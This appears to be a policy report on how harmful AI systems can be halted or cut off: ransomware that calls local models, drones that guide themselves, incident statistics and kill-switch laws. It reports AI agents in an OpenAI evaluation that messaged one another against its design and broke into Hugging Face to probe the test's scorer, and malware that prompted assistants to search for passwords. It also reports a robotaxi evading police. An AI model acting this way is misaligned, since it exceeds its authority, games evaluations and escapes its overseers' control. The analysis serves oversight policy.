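Criminal law has to cover those cases, and it varies by country. Free Press Journal reports that the UK has made it illegal to adapt a model to produce abuse material or to distribute such a model, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. IWF found no US federal law that explicitly criminalises these models. It also notes a district court ruling that purely private possession of AI-generated material may have constitutional protection, although production does not. The EU's 2011 directive on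 child sexual abuse lets member states exempt some synthetic images that a person makes and keeps for private use, if no images of real children were used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. As of March 2026, EU negotiators were working on a revision that would also criminalise possessing a model designed to produce abuse material.

If the file is illegal, police can seize the computer, which stops the model and takes away the files on it. But they first have to learn whose computer to seize.

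### Malware that consults a model

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. It needs an infected computer, and a model running on that computer can write some of its code.

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. Infosecurity Magazine describes a program with versions for Windows and Linux that sent prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The program reached the model through Ollama, which lets people run models on their own hardware. As in an ordinary agent, the model wrote short scripts and the program executed them. According to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), the scripts searched the victim's disk and copied files out.

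It was also a university experiment. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University's engineering school built it under the name "Ransomware 3.0". They wanted to show that a language model could run a complete attack with no human operator. ESET's researchers found a sample on VirusTotal, a malware analysis platform, and mistook it for real ransomware, a university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware for *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*.

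A "locally hosted" model doesn't have to run on the infected computer. Gpt-oss:20b takes up about 13 gigabytes and needs roughly 16 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many office computers have available. ESET pointed out that an attacker could instead connect the victim's network to another server that runs the model. Disconnecting the victim's network would then stop new scripts from arriving, whereas a model on the infected computer would keep running.

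Suppose ransomware of this kind encrypts 200 gigabytes of files at 100 megabytes a second, which takes about 33 minutes, and the owner notices after 5 minutes. If she unplugs the network cable, she stops any further theft of files, but the program still encrypts all 200 gigabytes. If she switches off the computer, she loses 30 gigabytes and saves 170. If she first isolated the machine and copied its memory, as responders often do, she would lose most of her files. But by switching off, she may lose an encryption key that existed only in memory.

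Stopping the model alone might not save the files either, because once the program has received a script that encrypts them, it can run the script without the model. Cutting off payments would not recover the files, though attackers would have less reason to encrypt them if they could never collect a ransom.

Ordinary ransomware can also encrypt files without a network, and criminals used it for decades before language models existed. A model can do work that would otherwise take a skilled programmer, and it can write different code for each victim, which makes the malware harder for security software to recognise. Backups protect against both kinds of ransomware if the infected computer cannot reach them.

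ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack when it announced the discovery, but attackers had already used related methods. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug, which used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. In August 2025 attackers inserted malicious code into Nx, a widely used software development tool. The code looked for AI assistants already installed on a developer's computer and prompted them to search for passwords and keys.

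Both attacks relied on hosted models, even though the Nx code used assistants on the victim's machine. A provider could have refused the requests, and cutting the network connection would have ended the inference. Neither attack is evidence that criminals have used a model that keeps working offline. The New York University prototype was meant to make such use plausible.

### Harm from a conversation

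A model can have effects through anyone who reads its output, and the person harmed may be the user. The wrongful-death suits that Perez cites concern ChatGPT, a hosted service, but a model running locally can also encourage a delusion or respond badly to someone in a crisis.

A company can detect and respond to signs of distress in conversations on its own servers, but nobody can do this for a stranger's conversations with an offline model. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. OpenAI could make the estimate only because the conversations took place on its servers. It can also show a crisis line, pass the conversation to a different model or restrict an account.

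Disconnecting the user's computer from the internet would not interrupt the conversation, and it might make it harder to find help. Halting the model would interrupt the conversation, but the user usually controls the machine and can restart it. Losing a model can also be distressing. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon restored the model for paying customers. Family members who want to stop someone from using a local model might therefore do better to arrange help before they delete it.

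### From a design to a weapon

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons comes from a drug-discovery model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company. Their model proposed potential drugs and normally avoided toxic molecules. While preparing for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made it favour toxicity. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic.

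The experiment needed no network connection while it ran, and anyone stopping it would have had to act early. The model generated an average of more than 110 molecules a minute, so stopping it after one hour would still have left a list of over 6,600.

The company did not make any of the molecules it designed, however. A model's prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule it proposes may be unstable or impractical to make. Someone who wanted to use one would need a way to produce it, the right ingredients and equipment, and enough skill to handle it safely. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had trained chemists, its own production plant, and a design that chemists had known since the 1930s, but the sarin it used was still impure.

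Urbina and colleagues were less reassured by this gap, warning that hundreds of companies will make molecules to order and that the business is poorly regulated. If they are right, controls on suppliers matter more than a network cut, because a supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether the design came from an offline model, a hosted one or a textbook. Blocking the buyer's payments could also delay the work, although blocking the model's payments would have no effect.

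### What novices could do with a model's help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well people can turn advice from language models into laboratory results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and also leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff gave neither group technical guidance.

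Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them. The study therefore found no sign that models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

The partial results were more favourable to the models. The group that used models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, although even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

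So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than against a modest one.

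Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice could not easily spot. Someone with more training might notice them and gain more from the same model.

The study also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, carried out the steps as separate tasks, and did not have to hide what they were doing. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

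The trial tested only hosted models, not offline ones, and everyone who used a model also had internet access. The conditions resembled offline use in one respect, because the developers' safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, were switched off. Internet access probably matters less than it seems, since disconnecting the computer that runs an offline model would not stop its user from watching videos on a phone.

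### Drones that lose their radio link

A drone with a model on board needs only its own motors to turn the model's output into movement. The war in Ukraine has given developers a strong reason to build such drones, because both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots.

In a common design, the pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the pilot's connection during the last part of the flight. The model is usually a compact vision system rather than a language model.

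The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate draws on interviews with people in Ukraine's military and drone industry, not a controlled test, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Orders suggest that militaries expect autonomous navigation to help. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

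Some drones may select their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. This claim comes from one side in the war, and it is unclear how well the drone worked. Ukraine's security service said that the drones it used to attack Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 could also continue with the help of AI if they lost their signal.

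Jamming cuts a drone's network link, which works well if the drone depends on its pilot. It can make matters worse if the drone guides itself, because it also blocks any order to abort. A self-guiding drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds, and nobody can call it back during that time if its link is jammed. Defenders have to shoot it down, catch it in a net or disable its electronics.

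Civilian drones handle the same problem with lost-link behaviour, a rule in the drone's software for what to do when the control signal disappears. The drone might hover for a few seconds in case the signal returns, then fly back to its starting point or land where it is. EU product rules require many classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, if that fails, to end the flight while reducing the danger to others.

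This stop is designed in beforehand. The absence of a message triggers it, just as a licensed chip stops when its licence runs out. The computation has to continue for a while, because a drone that halted its flight computer in mid-air would fall. The software cuts power to the motors only after the drone lands.

The rule can fail like any other software. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone that used no AI model, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it flying when it should have returned to its base, and it entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

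If a system stops when it loses its signal, anyone who can jam the signal can also stop it. For a delivery drone this is an acceptable risk, since the worst result is usually a late parcel or a damaged drone. An army does not want the enemy to be able to stop its weapons this way, so its engineers program them to continue to their targets when the signal is lost. People who build their own drones can choose either behavior, and product rules are unlikely to restrain someone who intends an attack.

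### How far offline models trail

An offline model can contribute only what its weights allow. Developers of the most capable models mostly don't release the weights, so people who want to work offline usually have to use an open-weight model. Epoch AI puts the average lag between open-weight models and the most capable models at four months since January 2026, which gives a rough limit on what an offline model can do. IWF also puts the lag at several months and reports that experts see it narrowing. The lag can vary widely between tasks, so an open-weight model that is four months behind on average might be much further behind in biology, for example.

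Hardware adds to the delay. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so someone at home has to use a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these smaller models trail the best ones by 6 to 12 months, or somewhat more.

Hong's participants received their last new model on 18 August 2025. If a four-month lag applied, open-weight models of similar general ability would have existed by about the end of that year. Even with a 12-month lag, a home computer could have run one by August 2026. So although the trial tested only hosted models, its results may now be a fair first guess at what an offline model could do for a novice. This assumes that general ability carries over to laboratory advice, which it may not, particularly if the developer left dangerous biology out of the training data.

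For several of the other harms, the lag makes little difference because the models are already good enough. Offenders make realistic abuse images with open-source models today. PromptLock used an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, and Urbina's molecule generator was a specialised system from 2022. Drones follow their targets with models that fit on a small circuit board. The lag offers more protection against harms that depend on the best available reasoning, such as expert help with a weapon or finding unknown software flaws. In those cases, it gives defenders a few months to see what the leading hosted models can do, while providers can still restrict them, and to prepare for when anyone can run the equivalent offline.

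The table below assumes that the model already runs on local hardware and that someone can reach it to stop it. A payment cut here means blocking payments to or from the people involved.

| Harm | What the output still needs | Does a network cut prevent it? | Does a payment cut prevent it? | Does a halt prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making abuse images | Nothing | No | No | Yes for new images, but existing files remain |
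| Distributing abuse images | A network link or a disk | Partly, since disks still work | Only some sales | No, once the files exist |
| Encrypting a victim's files | An infected computer | Not if the model runs on that computer | No, but it reduces the profit | Only for files not yet encrypted, and only if the malware stops too |
| Stealing a victim's files | An infected computer and a network link | Yes, for files not yet copied | No | Only if the malware stops too |
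| Harm to the user from conversation | The user | No | No | Yes, until the user restarts the model |
| Building a weapon from a model's advice | A person with materials, equipment and skill | No | It may delay purchases | Only before the model has given the advice |
| Attack by a self-guiding drone | The drone's motors and payload | No, and it blocks an order to abort | No, once the drone is in flight | Usually, but the drone may fall on someone |
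| Accident with a civilian drone that has a lost-link rule | The drone's motors | Usually, because the drone returns or lands | No | It may cause one, because the drone falls |

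## What was stopped in 2026, and what the law can order stopped

When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can stop its computation quickly if it knows it should. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew two hosted models after a US government order, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Hugging Face faced agents running on machines it could not identify, so it could only block their access. No law written for stopping AI systems played a part in any of these cases.

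### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A cyber evaluation that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep the evaluation's roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Perez's summary of an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

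According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from. This was a cut, because Hugging Face could deny the agents access to its own systems but had no control over the computers that ran them. The agents could keep running and could still try to reach others.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, and it told the public the next day. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion four days later, which matches the time since Hugging Face's disclosure, but it was a week after the attack ended. Some of the runs may have finished by then, but nobody had a reason to halt them over the attack until 20 July.

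Hugging Face cut the agents off before anyone knew where they came from, but halting them had to wait until someone found the right company. The cut protected only Hugging Face, so any other organisation the agents could reach that week would have needed its own defences.

An organisation has clear legal grounds to lock out a program that breaks in, but US law is less settled when the program only uses a service in ways its owner dislikes. In 2000 a court granted eBay an injunction against a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, after eBay's technical blocks had failed to keep it out. Three years later California's Supreme Court held that the same legal claim does not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer nor impair its functioning. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that was copying data from its site, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the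 block. LinkedIn eventually prevailed by relying on its user agreement, more than five years after the dispute began. Perez expects these cases to be the starting point for disputes over whether a service may block an AI agent.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 added classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employed. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

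The order required Anthropic to cut off some users. The company could have complied and kept running both models for US citizens, but it had no way to sort its users by nationality. It therefore withdrew the models from everyone, which stopped inference for all users. According to a report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The halt did not affect the weights, Anthropic's other models or the agent programs on customers' computers, which could switch to another model. Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable capabilities. If so, people lost access to this product but could still get a capability similar to the one that worried the government.

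Restoring access took much longer than removing it. The government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The classifier was a far narrower remedy than the stop because it affected only one kind of request. Anthropic might have avoided the general withdrawal if it could have deployed such a classifier on 12 June and the government had accepted it as sufficient.

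Anthropic contested the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis beyond citing national-security authorities. An executive order from early June recognises risks from advanced AI but states that it does not create a mandatory licensing or approval scheme for new models. That month, the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The request rested on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest.

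### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause followed the training run of 20 September in which the automatic stop failed. In a statement quoted by Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

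The phrase "with tool-use" is ambiguous. If it describes only inference, OpenAI halted training and evaluation completely. If it describes all three activities, training without tools could also continue. The press generally reported a pause in training.

On either reading, OpenAI's pause did not cover inference without tools. A model could still answer a question, but without a program to search the web or run code for it. For inference, then, the pause closed the technical channels through which a model could act and left only people.

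OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. The Insider reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Training therefore stopped for about a week. It is less clear when evaluations and inference with tools resumed. OpenAI had imposed the pause on itself, so it could decide when to end it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Cases like these are unusual because somebody intervened. Perez studied how often that happens using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400.

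1. Was the AI system central to the harm? This question excluded 187 incidents and left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could someone have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing element technology or legal authority?

Neither model saw the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set before applying them to the whole collection, and he personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm.

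| What interrupted the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The built-in kill switch was the rarest kind of stop. Institutions made the other 209 stops, for example when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 or when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Perez's categories mostly record who intervened, so they don't show how many stops ended the computation and how many cut off the system's means of action.

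Deciding what counts as a stop is also hard. Perez includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one ran into a small child. He excludes withdrawals made after a completed harm, but the two decisions look rather similar.

Perez found no incident among the 1,213 in which a stop was impossible in principle. Of the 972 systems that nobody stopped, 340 could have been stopped by means that were available but not used. In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible but the means were missing. In 506 of those, or 80%, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or compel its use. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias,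 but no institution had the job of suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

The overall figure hides a sharp difference between kinds of system.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
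| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems without autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The usual obstacle for agentic systems was technical, but only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A car that fails to recognise a lorry has a different problem from an agent whose password nobody revokes, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that new legal powers are the main thing missing. Perez classifies only two cases in the database as resistance to being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

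Agentic systems were interrupted in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems without autonomy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if autonomy itself made systems harder to stop. Institutions may watch autonomous systems more closely, or these systems may pose greater risks that prompt intervention. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The study's database depends on public reports, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to be reported. The true proportion of dangerous systems that someone stops could therefore be well above 20%. All the incidents also predate the June withdrawal, the July intrusion and the September pause.

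The two models that coded the incidents agreed on what stopped a system in 80% of them, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They also agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it, so the comparison between agents and other systems needs particular caution. Perez re-examined 24 difficult or important cases on which the models agreed and changed the coding of 5, which shows that both models can make the same mistake.

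The 80% figure for missing authority depends heavily on how Perez coded harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms. He counted them as legal gaps, although he acknowledged in his coding guide that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. If all 236 informational harms in the legal column moved to the technical one, the share lacking legal authority would fall from 80% to 43%. That is an extreme assumption, because not all of them involve such content, but it shows that a reader's view of deepfakes can change which gap looks larger.

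### Laws that reach a running system

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies to see whether governments are filling the legal gap. Seven contain binding stop provisions, and only three of these apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The other four apply to a service or its use. In China, regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Most of these are cuts, because the underlying model can keep running for others.

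Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most here. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A robot or vehicle may need its controller to keep computing until it reaches a safe state. A drone, for example, has to land before it cuts its motors. The article can therefore require stopping a machine's movement before, or perhaps instead of, stopping its computation.

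Article 26(5) obliges a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It can do this without stopping the model for anyone else. Both duties fall on private companies and their staff, and no public authority has the power to press the button or order someone else to. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but for a system that breaks the rules they may give the company up to fifteen working days to act. The EU's Digital Omnibus has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

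Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models, on which other products run, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. A provider of a hosted model might comply by refusing European customers while its servers kept running the model for everyone else. The provider of an open-weight model could remove its download page but not the copies people already had.

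South Korea has a more direct emergency power. Under Article 60 of its informatization law, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Shutting down the system would stop its computation, although cutting off a machine's means of action might sometimes prevent the injury faster.

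Under the Korean provision, an agency could order a company to activate an emergency shutdown function that the company never installed, because the science minister may recommend that companies build one in but cannot require it under this article. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, without a dedicated organisation, would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown function. It authorises an order to halt only after an investigation has found a breach of safety duties.

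Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail in these duties.

The United States has no equivalent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to undermine controls, but give no official the authority to interrupt the model. Twelve states have passed companion chatbot laws that require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires operators to end the conversation. The voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed in September recommends controls and audits but does not address how to stop a running system.

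Company policies have the same gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each describe circumstances in which they would delay or withhold development or deployment, but Perez found no commitment in their policies to keep models interruptible once they are running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the US government an emergency power. The bill would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company operating it offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

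Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain four capabilities.

| Capability in the bill | Halt or cut | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Halt of inference | Customers' agent programs, including tool calls they have already received |
| Terminate user access | Cut for users' programs and halt of inference on their behalf | The company's own use of the model |
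| Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use | The same, but only for the selected users | The model, for everyone else |
| Shut down the technology | Halt | Unclear, because the bill does not define "shut down" |

The bill lists "shut down" separately from stopping inference, which suggests that shutting down covers something more. Its definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so a shutdown might extend to agent programs that the company runs, though not necessarily to programs on a customer's computer.

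None of the four capabilities involves revoking an agent's credentials at outside services, freezing its accounts or disconnecting machinery. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider more gradual measures, including slowing inference, disabling individual capabilities and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Disabling web access, for example, would be a cut, while slowing inference would be neither a halt nor a cut. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes some of these measures as requirements, but the bill only requires the department to consider them.

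The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill includes four types of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the system's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
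- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The company would carry out the order, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through audits, data from the system or an inspection. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restore the service.

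A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

### Whether the bill would have helped in 2026

The bill's sponsors were responding to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the intrusion began inside an OpenAI test. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the whole incident arose from structured testing, a term the bill does not define.

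OpenAI also had not released the model, according to reporting relayed by Broadband Breakfast, while the bill covers systems that a company makes available to others. Even a released model might not be covered at first, because the revenue test is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, Fable 5 would not have qualified in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. The test would be easier to meet if the phrase means a company's AI systems in general. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could probably close this gap, but a company facing a shutdown order would have a reason to dispute the definitions.

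To issue an emergency order, the government also has to know which company to send it to. From 11 July to 20 July nobody, including OpenAI, knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the government could not have ordered the right company to stop. The bill's reporting duty might not have helped, because it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

The bill fits the June withdrawal better, since Anthropic controlled the model and could stop it quickly. It might have protected the company, because the Secretary would have had to identify a covered incident, order a proportionate response and report to Congress. A demonstrated way around a model's safeguards would not obviously meet any of the four definitions. The government could still have used its export-control powers, which the bill does not take away.

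### Objections and rival proposals

The most basic limitation is that a company can stop only the copies it controls. In Computer Weekly, a critic named Marlin argues that criminals could run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any US order, so the bill "controls providers, not crime". Perez notes that none of the forty instruments he surveyed addresses the hubs where people download models. A law requiring hubs to remove a dangerous model could at least slow its spread.

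Marlin also objects that halting an agent does not undo its earlier actions, such as establishing a presence on a target network. He wants a stop to reach "what the agent can do and touch, not just its thinking". His objection is a reason for the bill to also cover cutting off an agent's means of action. However, banks, cloud companies and the owners of the affected networks would have to make many of those cuts, and the bill does not regulate them unless they also qualify as AI companies.

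The power to order a shutdown could also be misused. Marlin warns that attackers might steal a shutdown mechanism, fake an order or hold the mechanism for ransom. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stresses that the administration of the day would decide when to act. Companies could challenge an order in court, but a service might stay offline for weeks before judges ruled. Officials might also act too late, because the bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred, which for some incidents means after ten deaths.

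Vague triggers would make these problems worse. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of two other proposals from November 2026. The SAFE AI Act, outlined by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would authorise the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Recommendations from California's governor would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Neither summary specifies what evidence would be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act is more precise about deaths and damage, but its reference to a system pursuing an unintended goal could cover anything from an escape attempt to an ordinary malfunction. Separating these cases would depend heavily on the requirement that an order be proportionate.

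Two earlier California bills failed to become law. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and every derivative under their control. It also would not have covered copies outside the developer's control. The PAUSE Act would have halted one conversation at a time, without affecting other users. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from responding until a person had reviewed the situation.

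Congress had not enacted the AI Kill Switch Act by the beginning of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not pass by 3 January, he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and the party won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau, Frame and colleagues also expect that states may move faster than Congress. California's governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January on the state's recommendations, including the shutdown power.

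## Shutting down the internet, payments or power to stop AI at large scale

In a hypothetical emergency where an AI system had spread to thousands of machines that nobody could list, no single company could stop it. A government might then consider shutting down something the machines share, such as the internet, the payment system or the electricity grid.

### Five measures and four places

The table below assumes that each copy has its weights and agent program on the same hardware. If the program used a hosted model, an internet shutdown would also halt its inference. A delayed halt results from cutting off something the computation will need later, such as money or fuel.

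| Measure | Developer's data centre | Rented servers | Connected private computer | Offline machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing data centres | Halt, because the chips stop | Halt, if the order covers cloud companies | Partial cut, because it loses services hosted in the closed buildings | No effect, because it runs elsewhere |
| Internet shutdown | Cut, though the building's internal network still works | Cut, and the customer can't log in to stop the copy | Cut, because the copy keeps computing | No effect, because it has no connection to lose |
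| Payment freeze | Cut, then perhaps a delayed halt if the developer can't pay for electricity | Cut, then a delayed halt when the cloud company suspends the account | Cut, because nobody charges for its computing by the hour | No effect, because it can't make payments anyway |
| Power cut | Delayed halt, when the backup generators run out of fuel | Delayed halt, for the same reason | Halt for a desktop, delayed halt for a laptop | The same, unless it has its own generator or solar panels |
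| Electromagnetic pulse | Possible halt, but the building may shield the chips | Possible halt, with the same shielding | Possible halt, especially with long cables attached | Possible halt, but less likely for a laptop running on its battery |

Only a power cut or an electromagnetic pulse could stop an offline machine, and these would probably harm people the most. Closing data centres would leave copies running on private computers, but it would stop the most capable copies, since the largest models need several data-centre chips.

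A payment freeze would be slow to stop an AI system. Prepaid credit can keep rented processors running for days, and a provider may keep serving customers who can't pay. When Greece restricted payments abroad in the summer of 2015, Apple gave Greek users of its iCloud storage service an extra 30 days free. An AI system might benefit from the same leniency, while people who depend on card payments for food would be affected within hours.

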